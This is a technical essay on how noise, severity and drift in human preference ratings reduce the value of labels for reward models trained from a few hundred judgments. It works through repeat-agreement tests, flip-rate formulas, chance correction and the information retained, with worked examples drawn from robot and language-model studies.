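# Noise and drift in human preference ratings, and their effect on reward models trained from few labels

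## How a reward model learns from human ratings, and how ratings go wrong

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour or text to predict how people would judge it. Engineers build one when they want a machine to do something that people can recognise but nobody can write down as a formula, such as scrambling an egg or summarising a letter well. They then use its scores to train a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions (in a robot) or words (in a language model). The policy tries things out and shifts towards whatever scores highly, a process called reinforcement learning. Everything the policy learns this way depends on the original human judgments. But people judge the same thing differently on different occasions, and their standards drift as they work. A project with only a few hundred judgments has little good data to offset the bad.

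### From judgments to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set a pattern for training robots that much later work follows. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in a simulator, producing recordings, and keeps training against the latest version of the reward model. Software cuts clips of one or two seconds from the recordings and shows them in pairs to a rater, who picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared. The reward model, a neural network, adjusts to fit all the answers so far, counting an "equal" answer as half a vote for each clip and leaving out "cannot compare" answers.

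The fitting needs a rule that connects scores with answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

R(A) is the reward model's score summed over clip A. Equal scores give 50%, and a wider gap gives a more confident prediction. Only the gap counts: adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. Training then lowers the loss, summed over all comparisons:

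loss = −ln P(the answer that the rater gave)

Suppose the model scores clip A at 1.5 and clip B at 0.5. The gap of 1 gives a predicted 73% chance that the rater prefers A. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.27. If the rater picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.73, nearly three times as large. The larger gradient is desirable when the unexpected answer corrects the model, but an accidental click gets the same extra weight. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps any predicted probability at 95%. For an accidental click on a pair with a gap of 8, this reduces the loss from 8 to about 3.

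The language-model version differs mainly in its materials. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had raters pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Their reward model started as a language model that could already write summaries, with a new output that gives a single number, and it learned from the same loss. The policy then trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to raise this quantity:

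r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the probability the policy gives the summary, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores can't be trusted far outside that range. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem in the video game Pong, in a test with simulated answers. When they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

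### Forms of feedback

People can give feedback in forms other than a simple comparison. A scalar rating gives a single item a number, say from 0 to 10, and a yes-or-no answer ("good" or "bad") is a rating with two values. An ordinal rating puts the item in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", and training uses only the order of the classes, as in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). A graded comparison states which of two items is better and by how much.

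Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, add forms of feedback that require more from the person. In a demonstration the person performs the task, and in a correction the person improves on a recorded attempt. A description assigns a value to a kind of situation instead of a single clip, and a descriptive preference ranks two kinds of situation. Metz and colleagues fitted ratings and descriptions with squared error and all other feedback with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating each demonstration as preferred to random behaviour.

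### Four terms in a rating

A simple error model splits a rating into parts:

rating of item x at time t = true value of x − rater's severity + drift at time t + random error

The true value is the score an item deserves by the standard the project wants to teach. Severity is a rater's stable tendency to score lower than other raters, so it enters with a minus sign. Drift is a change in the rater's standard over time. For example, a clip might deserve a 7 out of 10. A severe rater who takes a point off everything would give it a 6. Late in the session, the robot has improved and the rater has come to expect more, so drift takes off another point. The rater then misses a clumsy movement at the end of the clip, which adds a point. The recorded rating is 6, and nobody can tell from that number alone how it came about.

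All of these occur in practice. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes severe raters in hate-speech labelling as having a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed the same robot clips to 90 people and found that their average ratings varied widely. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) describe drift in a search task, where people at first reward an agent for exploring but later penalise the same exploring because they now expect it to head for the goal. As an example of random error, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), report a rater who gave 47 and then 1, out of 100, to an AI reply that merely repeated the user's words. The 1 is right, and the rater seems to have given the 47 without reading the reply.

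The split comes from psychometrics, where statisticians have long had to separate a candidate's ability from an examiner's strictness. Their many-facet Rasch model works on the odds of the next score up instead of the score itself. In the form that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to summaries, the log of those odds equals the summary's quality, minus the rater's severity, minus the strictness of the criterion, minus a threshold for that step of the scale. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets severity change over time. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add a rater's bias towards particular subjects, the influence of the score the rater gave just before, and gradual change in how sharply the rater tells good from bad. This last effect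 matters in long sessions, since a tired rater may get worse at telling good from bad without becoming stricter. The four-term model leaves out all of these effects, but a couple of hundred judgments from one person would hardly be enough to estimate the extra parameters anyway.

It is useful to distinguish random error, severity and drift because they distort ratings in different ways. Averaging repeated ratings from the same rater reduces random error but not severity. With a single rater, severity lowers every scalar rating equally, so the ranking of the items stays the same. If the rater gives yes-or-no answers, severity shifts the threshold between "good" and "bad", which changes the labels of items near it. Drift can distort the ranking even with one rater, because a good clip late in the session may score below a mediocre one from the start.

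### Errors that the four terms miss

Random errors favour no particular item, but some errors favour items with a certain feature, and a reward model can learn to rely on the same feature. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored one request for help in sabotaging a reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm and an equivalent request, in different technical wording, at 0. A reward model could learn from such ratings that certain vocabulary makes a request harmless, and more labels from the same rater would only reinforce the error.

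Whether a feature-driven judgment is an error depends on the goal. In the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, and in some pairs most of them preferred the clip that scored lower on the task's true reward because the other one looked clumsy. Those labels are wrong if the only goal is to finish the task, but valuable if the goal is a robot that people are comfortable watching. Summary length is similar. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it, the preference for their model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. A longer summary may be better because it covers more, or it may only look better.

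The model also assumes that the rater has a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues report that one rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to believe that these scores reflect any true value. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers that people give only because someone asked. In robot learning, this typically happens when two clips are nearly identical. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that pairs chosen because several reward models disagreed about them often looked the same to people, and so it let raters skip pairs. The interface in *Residual Reward Models* instead discouraged "equal" answers and displayed each clip's true reward as a tiebreaker, so an answer on a close pair may reflect the simulator's reward rather than a human preference.

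Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an answer with no preference behind it should be dropped, while a question whose wording steers the answer should be repaired. They accept that a richer noise model, with extra parameters for each rater and item, could account for both cases, but maintain that the two call for different treatment. They also point out that more and less consistent raters differ systematically in their scores. In one dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, but the argument for treating the two cases differently does not depend on it.

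Raters can also disagree when neither has made an error. Suppose one owner of a kitchen robot wants it fast and another wants it gentle, and each gives the same answers every time. A reward model fitted to the average would suit neither of them. This differs from noise, which is a rater's departure from their own settled judgment. People can also differ because they read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't expose this, because each rater is consistent, but a clearer question would fix it. Agreement rates mix all of these causes together. In the summary project, raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, but these figures don't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness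 and how much from taste.

### Feedback budgets

The feedback budget is the total number of queries a project can put to its raters. In robot studies it is often very small. Participants in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) answered 10 queries for each method tested. Kharyal and colleagues asked each participant for 100 ratings per task. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot to press a button. Christiano and colleagues used 700 queries for each of their standard simulated-robot tasks, 900 for a backflip and 5,500 for Atari games. A crowd can provide more feedback with little work from each person. The 109 volunteers in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) each saw 30 pairs of images and took about two minutes. Language-model projects can use far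 more feedback. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, though an earlier summarisation project they cite used ratings of only 2,500 summaries.

A rater must watch two clips to compare them but only one to rate it, so the same number of queries can take different amounts of effort. For this reason, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) plots its results against minutes of feedback.

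The number of labels is sometimes limited less by money than by who can give them. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of non-expert labour for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. If only a physiotherapist can tell whether a walking aid moves well, the number of labels depends on how many questions that physiotherapist is willing to answer. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* suggests asking one person for no more than about a hundred answers. A robot that should suit its owner needs the owner's answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) studies this case, though with scripted users.

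A new task can also leave a project with few usable labels again. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to save queries by aiming them at the task features that earlier teaching left unclear. In simulation, their method beat a standard one by up to 30.8% when queries were few. Live teaching has the tightest limit, because the person scores the agent while it learns and then leaves. Ji and Chen used recordings of 50 people who had each spent 5 or 10 minutes per task. Using every query at the start is also risky, as the endless Pong rallies showed, because some need to be kept until the policy does things worth judging.

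According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robot research on human preferences replaces people with a programmed reward function because people are expensive. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors. Simulated studies therefore usually underestimate how many labels are needed from people, though not by a fixed factor. On most of the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers were 50% to 100% as efficient as simulated ones. On one task, they were more efficient, apparently because the raters had instructions to favour a robot that stood upright.

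### A project with 200 judgments

For example, a project at the small end of this range might train a robot arm to press a button using at most 200 judgments, all from one rater. When this rater judges the same clip as "good" or "bad" twice, the two answers match 76% of the time. This percentage is the rater's repeat agreement.

The 76% figure comes from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues had 45 online workers give yes-or-no answers on 100 three-second clips of this task, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. Each session took about half an hour. On average, the workers repeated 76.3% of their answers. This is about midway between guessing and perfect repetition, since a rater who tossed a coin each time would match the earlier answer half the time. The researchers deliberately chose an easy task, and only minutes passed between the two showings, so a harder task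 or a longer gap could give a lower figure. On the other hand, a project's own expert may well be more careful than lightly screened online workers. Some of the changed answers will also come from drift rather than random error.

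## Measuring how consistent the raters are

The simplest way for a project to measure its rater's consistency is to ask some questions twice. With a few assumptions, the project can also use the repeat agreement, A, to estimate the flip rate, ε, which is the probability that a two-way label is the opposite of the rater's settled judgment.

### Running a repeat test

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between and in a different session if possible. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the original $5,000. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is difficult for a small project because 5% to 8% of 200 judgments is only 10 to 16. To get 20 repeats, the button-pressing project would have to use 20 of its 200 judgments, leaving 180 for new clips. The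 second answers can still go into the training data, so the loss is somewhat smaller than 20 judgments.

The repeats should be a random sample, because some clips are harder to judge than others. A project that repeats only its doubtful clips will underestimate how consistent the raters are on the rest. The interface should hide the earlier answer and give no sign that a clip is a repeat.

When a rater sees the same comparison a second time, the two items should swap places. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this when its raters judged how similar two responses were. Without the swap, a bored rater who always picks the clip on the left would seem perfectly consistent, but with it, that rater's answers never match.

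The gap between the two showings is a compromise, because the rater may remember the first answer after a few minutes, while the rater's standard may have shifted after a few weeks. Repeats also make the session longer, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that retesting can encourage carelessness and lower standards as people tire. Scattering the repeats among new clips is therefore better than putting them in a block at the end. Tracking how a standard shifts during a session requires a different design, in which the rater sees the same anchor items several times.

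### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose the rater has a settled answer for every clip and gives the opposite answer with probability ε each time. The two answers match if both are the settled one or if both are flips:

A = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Multiplying this out gives A = 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and therefore

2A − 1 = 1 − 4ε + 4ε² = (1 − 2ε)²

If the rater gives the settled answer more often than not, solving for ε gives

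ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

For an agreement rate of A = 0.763, 2A − 1 is 0.526, its square root is 0.725, and the flip rate ε is about 0.14. Out of 100 repeated clips, about 74 get the settled answer twice, 2 get the opposite answer twice, and 24 get one of each. The flip rate is well below the 24% of changed answers because only one of the two ratings in each changed pair is a flip.

A noisy label keeps roughly (1 − 2ε)² of the information in a clean label. This share, called the retained information, determines how many extra labels a project needs, which is calculated in the next section.

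| Repeat agreement A | Flip rate ε | Retained information 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.80 |
| 85% | 8% | 0.70 |
| 76.3% | 14% | 0.53 |
| 68% | 20% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 28% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

This table assumes that raters forget their first answers, make independent errors on the two showings, and don't drift, but real raters break these assumptions. If a rater remembers a fifth of the repeated clips and copies the old answers, agreement rises from 76% to 81%, and the estimated flip rate falls from 14% to 11%. If the camera angle hides the button in one clip, the rater may make the same mistake twice, which also lowers the estimate because the test counts it as agreement. Drift raises the estimate, because the formula treats every label that drift changes as a random error.

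Another assumption is that every clip has the same flip rate. A rater will seldom flip on an obvious success and will often flip on a borderline clip, so the estimated average flip rate is too low. In the extreme case, the rater is certain about 53% of the clips and tosses a coin for the other 47%. Repeat agreement is still about 76%, but the average flip rate is 24%. An agreement of 76% is compatible with any average flip rate from 14% to 24%, provided that no clip flips more than half the time. The retained information is less sensitive to this assumption, because 2A − 1 equals the average of (1 − 2ε)² across clips even when their flip rates differ.

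### Correcting for chance

A percentage of agreement means little unless one knows what guessing would achieve. The benchmark is 50% only if the two labels are equally common. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that makes up 95% of the answers. Random answers then match 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so an agreement of 90% is worse than chance. The usual correction is

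κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where C is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means that the rater does no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement.

When "good" and "bad" are equally common, C is 0.5 and κ equals 2A − 1, which is also the retained information. When one label is more common, κ and the retained information differ, and the flip rate becomes misleading. Suppose a rater calls 95% of clips "good" and repeats 90.5% of the answers. The formula gives a flip rate of 5%, which looks excellent, but κ is 0. Every clip may have been good and every "bad" label a slip, in which case a reward model could learn nothing about bad clips from these labels. A pilot should therefore use clips for which both answers are reasonably common, and the project should report κ next to A.

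Scalar ratings need a different measure, because few people give exactly the same number out of 100 twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two ratings as consistent if they lie within 15 points on a 100-point scale or within 1 point on a five-point scale. This makes chance agreement more of a problem, since two random picks on a five-point scale lie within a point of each other 52% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can count a difference of one point less than a difference of three.

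### The sampling error of a pilot

With n repeats, the standard error of A is √(A(1 − A)/n). For 20 repeats and A = 0.763, this is 0.095, and the 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.95, which corresponds to flip rates from 30% down to 3%. For a project with 200 labels, that range includes both nearly useless and excellent raters.

The formula is also rough for such small samples. A pilot of 20 can't produce exactly 76.3%. The closest result is 15 matches, for which the more accurate Wilson interval is 0.53 to 0.89, and the lower end is almost at the level of guessing. With 100 repeats, as many as each worker completed in the button-pressing study, the interval would be 0.68 to 0.85. Estimating A to within 5 percentage points would take about 280 repeats, more than the project's whole budget.

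A pilot of 20 repeats can still rule out extremes. A rater who tossed a coin each time would match 15 or more answers out of 20 only about 2% of the time, and one with a true agreement of 95% would almost never score as low as 15. But Ghafouri and colleagues are too optimistic in claiming that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably. Their advice to exclude or review raters below a threshold is risky at this sample size. If ten raters all had a true agreement of 76%, the unluckiest would typically score about 60%, and dropping that person would gain the project nothing. With only one rater, it is sensible to plan with the estimated flip rate of 14% and then check whether the plan would still work at 30%.

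Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha have no equally simple formula for the standard error, but resampling can estimate it. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared people's labels for the same texts before and after the main job, and tested the changes by redrawing the set of texts at random 10,000 times. Redrawing whole texts keeps all the labels for one text together, which matters because those labels are not independent. A project that rates clips can redraw whole clips in the same way.

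### Errors that repetition can't reveal

A rater who mixed up the "good" and "bad" buttons would reverse every label and still score 100% for repeat agreement. More realistically, the rater in the robot project might call a clip "good" whenever the arm touches the button, although the project wants the button fully pressed. The answers would be very consistent, but the robot would learn only to touch buttons. Repeat agreement doesn't measure severity either, because a rater who is always too harsh also gives consistent answers.

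A second rater may not expose a mistake, because people who read the same ambiguous instructions may all misunderstand them in the same way. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They distinguish reliability (whether a second measurement gives the same result) from validity (whether the result is correct), and warn against treating agreement between raters as evidence of validity.

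Finding such errors requires other checks. The similarity study mentioned above, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, included pairs of identical responses to see whether raters recognised them as identical. The robot project could add a few clips with an obvious answer, such as one where the arm touches the button without pressing it. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. With a single rater, a short conversation about a few clips would serve the same purpose, ideally before the first paid judgment.

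### Repeat agreement in published studies

Few publications on natural language processing report repeat agreement, according to a review in *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own experiments, people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, close to the 24% in the button-pressing study despite the different material. For a label with two options, a 25% inconsistency rate would mean a flip rate of about 15%. The conversion doesn't hold for labels with more options, because there are more ways to disagree.

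*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures consistency over a longer gap, as part of a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, with one reply in each pair written with access to their personal details and the other without. Nobody else can say which reply a participant ought to prefer, so asking again is one of the few ways to check a rating. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of them (68%).

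Taken at face value, 68% means a flip rate of 20%. But participants could also answer "about the same", and moving from a preference to a tie counted as a mismatch, so outright reversals may have been rarer. There were also only 75 answers. If they were independent, the 95% interval around 68% would run from 57% to 79%, but they came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The same participants were more consistent when they had felt strongly. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (74%) they had first marked "much better", but only 17 of the 29 (59%) they had marked "slightly better". The researchers then left the slight preferences out of the data for their reward model, which reduced 673 strict preferences to 291. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that slight preferences will be less consistent, since a smaller gap in reward makes the choice less certain. The size of the difference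 is much less clear, because the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11. The repeat test by itself is therefore weak grounds for discarding more than half of the preferences. Slight preferences that are repeated 59% of the time still contain some information.

People can be far more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters scored similarity on a five-point scale and rated some pairs again after a substantial delay. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Random ratings would often be that close too, but they would be unlikely to be that close every time unless there were very few repeats. The raters agreed much less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha between raters was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters therefore seem to have had different but fairly steady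 ideas of what counts as similar in meaning.

Sometimes raters' first answers are worse than their second. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with their own old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other's new scores at 0.68. Equal random error on both passes is unlikely to explain this, because the raters would then agree with each other no better than with themselves. They had probably moved towards a shared understanding of the scale. The choice of texts exaggerates the effect, because the raters had originally differed by more than 50 points on some of them, and at least one of those first scores was likely to be poor. Still, a project would benefit from giving its rater some practice clips before the pilot, so that early learning isn't counted as noise.

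### Inconsistency and lenient ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for replies from language models, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM they found 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and the scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them (20%). This percentage doesn't measure how often people score the same item differently, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had both identical prompts and identical replies. Another 70 had identical prompts but different replies, which may deserve different scores.

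When the model also had to be the same, 44 cases remained, including the greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100. The average difference was 35 points. But the group included only cases where the scores differed by at least 15, so it shows how much a person's ratings can vary, not how often they do. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 reflected no real preference. These were 18 routine exchanges, such as greetings, and 7 answers to factual questions. They used the type of content to make this judgment, so the link between trivial content and absent preferences is partly a result of how they classified the cases.

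PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the comparison is between prompts that make the same request in different words. Across three such pairs, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs show why rewording is a different test from repetition. For a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were nearly equal (48 and 49), which looks like random error. For a request to sabotage a reactor, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. In that pair the wording itself shifted ratings in one direction, and adding raters would not remove the shift.

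The 13-point gap in harm ratings between more and less consistent raters also comes from PluriHarms. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. PluriHarms measured inconsistency without using repeat ratings. For each rater, it divided the variance of the scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. A careful rater who sees large differences between prompts on the same theme will get a high value, so a high value may reflect fine distinctions as well as carelessness.

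They report that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes a simulation of this with panels of five raters, where "harmful" means a score above 50. Compared with drawing panels from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts, but drawing only from the less consistent half also changed it for 11. The more consistent half is also stricter, so selecting them would change some labels even if consistency had no bearing on accuracy. The researchers say it remains an open question whether filtering or weighting raters this way improves a reward model.

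Among 97 PluriHarms raters, demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a project can't expect to find consistent raters by selecting for those traits. Inconsistency varied more between themes than between people, so a rater's consistency on one task is a poor guide to their consistency on another. The repeats in a pilot should therefore come from the task that the reward model has to learn.

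### Labels that contradict a scripted reward

Robot researchers can often also check human labels against a scripted reward, which a simulator calculates for each clip. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked human comparisons from Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot hand manipulates objects. On two versions of a pen task, the human labels contradicted the scripted reward 60% and 55% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this disagreement noise and describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

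Random error is a poor explanation for the 60% rate. A person who tried to follow the scripted reward but made random mistakes would contradict it less than half the time, and pure guessing would give 50%. At 60%, the labels favoured the clip with the lower reward more often than not. The raters may have followed another criterion, perhaps how natural the movement looked, or the labels could have been recorded incorrectly. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the 55% rate, since the standard error for 100 labels would be 5 percentage points.

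The training results are hard to explain if the labels were pure noise. When Yang and colleagues artificially flipped labels in a different simulated task, the performance of preference-based methods dropped as the flip rate approached 50%. Labels worse than coin tosses should have pushed the policies towards low reward, but on the two pen tasks their policies scored 70 and 89, and an older method scored 76 and 75. The labels may have contained useful information about something other than the scripted reward. Alternatively, the policies may have learned mostly from the recorded behaviour, since Yang and colleagues' settings for the pen tasks also include a term that rewards imitating it.

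A repeat test could separate self-contradiction from a different criterion. Let c be the share of labels that contradict the scripted reward, and d the share of pairs on which the rater's settled judgment differs from it. If flips are equally likely on all pairs, then

c = d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε, so d = (c − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If the Adroit raters had been as consistent as the workers in the button-pressing study, with a flip rate of 14%, a contradiction rate of 60% would mean that their settled judgment differed from the scripted reward on about 64% of pairs. More careful labelling would then make their labels contradict the scripted reward slightly more often. If the repeated answers had matched only about half the time, there would be no settled judgment to recover, and the project would need a clearer question or easier pairs.

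## Working out what noisy labels cost at a given budget

With a flip rate of 14%, a rater who labels 200 clips gets about 27 of them wrong. Reversing those 27 would give 200 clean labels, but nobody knows which ones they are, so the errors also make the correct labels less useful. The full set is about as useful as 105 clean labels.

### The value of a noisy label

Suppose the project wants to estimate p, the share of clips that the rater's settled judgment would call "good". If the flip rate is ε, the expected share of "good" labels is

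q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Flips push this share towards 50%. At a flip rate of 10%, q can only range from 10% to 90%, and a difference of 10 percentage points in p changes q by only 8. To get back to p, the project has to subtract ε from the observed share and divide by 1 − 2ε. The division magnifies the random error as well. With n labels,

variance of the estimate = q(1 − q) / [n(1 − 2ε)²]

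With clean labels, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. If half the clips are good, p and q are both 0.5, and the two variances differ only by the factor (1 − 2ε)². So n noisy labels then give the same precision as n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones, and the factor is the fraction of information retained. It is 0.64 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.36 at 20% and 0.16 at 30%.

For the button-pressing project, the retained information is 0.526, so the 200 noisy labels are worth 105 clean ones. Matching the precision of 200 clean labels would take about 380 noisy ones. The accuracy of these numbers depends on the repeat test used to estimate them. After a pilot of only 20 repeats, the 200 labels could be worth anything from 32 to 180 clean ones.

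Noise removes more of the information in labels when one answer is rare. If 90% of the clips are good and the flip rate is 10%, half of the "bad" labels are flips, and the retained information falls from 0.64 to 0.39. In a robot project, this problem will arise at the start of training, when nearly every attempt fails, and possibly again at the end, when nearly every attempt succeeds.

### Clear-cut comparisons

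Comparisons need a slightly different calculation, because the Bradley-Terry model already includes some chance that a rater prefers the worse clip. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds flips to the model with the same formula as above. If p is the Bradley-Terry chance of preferring A, the chance of observing that preference is q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The paper lets ε differ from pair to pair, but a constant ε is enough to show the effect of the flips.

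The aim is now to learn the gap in reward between the two clips. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an answer reveals about an unknown quantity, is p(1 − p) for a clean comparison. For a noisy one it is (1 − 2ε)²p²(1 − p)² / [q(1 − q)]. Dividing the second by the first gives

share of information kept = (1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

| Flip rate | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
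|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 14% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Clear-cut pairs lose more information to flipped labels because the size of a large gap can be estimated only from how often the weaker clip wins. At a gap of 2, the weaker clip should win 12% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. If 10% of labels are flipped, it wins nearly 20% of the time, and 45% of those wins are flips. At a gap of 4, flips account for 86% of the weaker clip's wins, so the labels provide very little evidence about whether the gap is 4 or 6.

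The flip rate in this table should cover only slips such as misclicks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who never slips will still sometimes change their answer, and a repeat test counts those changes too. If every pair had a gap of 1.84, such a rater would repeat 76.3% of the answers. Using the full 14% from a repeat test would therefore count the same randomness twice. The table also overstates the harm from slips if raters slip less often on obvious pairs, which seems likely for errors of judgment but less so for misclicks. The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed equals a flip rate of 5%, since half of random answers are right by chance. At that rate, a close pair keeps 0.81 of its information.

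### Bias and sampling error

More labels reduce some errors and leave others untouched. A rough formula for the squared error of a reward model separates the two:

error = b² + c/(n·r)

Here n is the number of labels, r is the retained information, and c depends on how much the reward model has to learn. The first term comes from the systematic bias, b, which covers any error that would remain with unlimited labels, such as a misunderstood instruction or an uncorrected shift in the rater's standard. The second term is the sampling error from having a limited number of labels with random mistakes.

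The assumption that sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/n has some theoretical support. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) study a rater who puts each attempt at a task into one of several classes. They prove that the distance between the estimated and true reward weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times 1/√n, so the bound on the squared distance shrinks as 1/n. The proof assumes that the reward is built from known features and that the attempts vary enough to tell those features apart. A neural network trained on 200 clips satisfies neither condition, so the formula is better for comparing budgets than for predicting the error at any one budget.

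An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Let c be 20 and b² be 0.02, and compare clean labels with labels at the button-pressing rater's flip rate:

| Labels | Error with clean labels | Error with 14% flips | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.120 | 0.210 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 30% |
| 20,000 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 4% |

Noise multiplies the sampling error by 1.9 in every row, which adds 0.09 to the error at 200 labels but only 0.0009 at 20,000. If the policy needs a reward model with an error below 0.15, noise pushes the error above that limit only at the smallest of the three budgets.

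The comparison reverses when measured in labels, because making up for the noise takes 180 extra labels at the small budget and about 18,000 at the large one. A project with 20,000 labels would have little reason to buy the extra 18,000, though, because nearly all of its remaining error is bias. In this example, bias becomes the larger part of the error at about 1,900 noisy labels, and beyond that point money is better spent on clearer instructions than on more labels.

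Random flips can themselves cause bias if the training ignores them. If 10% of comparisons are flipped, a flexible reward model fitted with the plain Bradley-Terry formula will estimate a gap of 2 as 1.4 and a gap of 4 as 2.0, even with unlimited labels. The order of the clips stays correct, but one serious fault that should lower a clip's score by 4 points now looks less bad than two minor faults that should lower it by 2 points each. A policy might then commit the serious fault to avoid the minor ones. A training loss that allows for flips can correct this if the project has a reasonable estimate of the flip rate.

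### Further problems at small budgets

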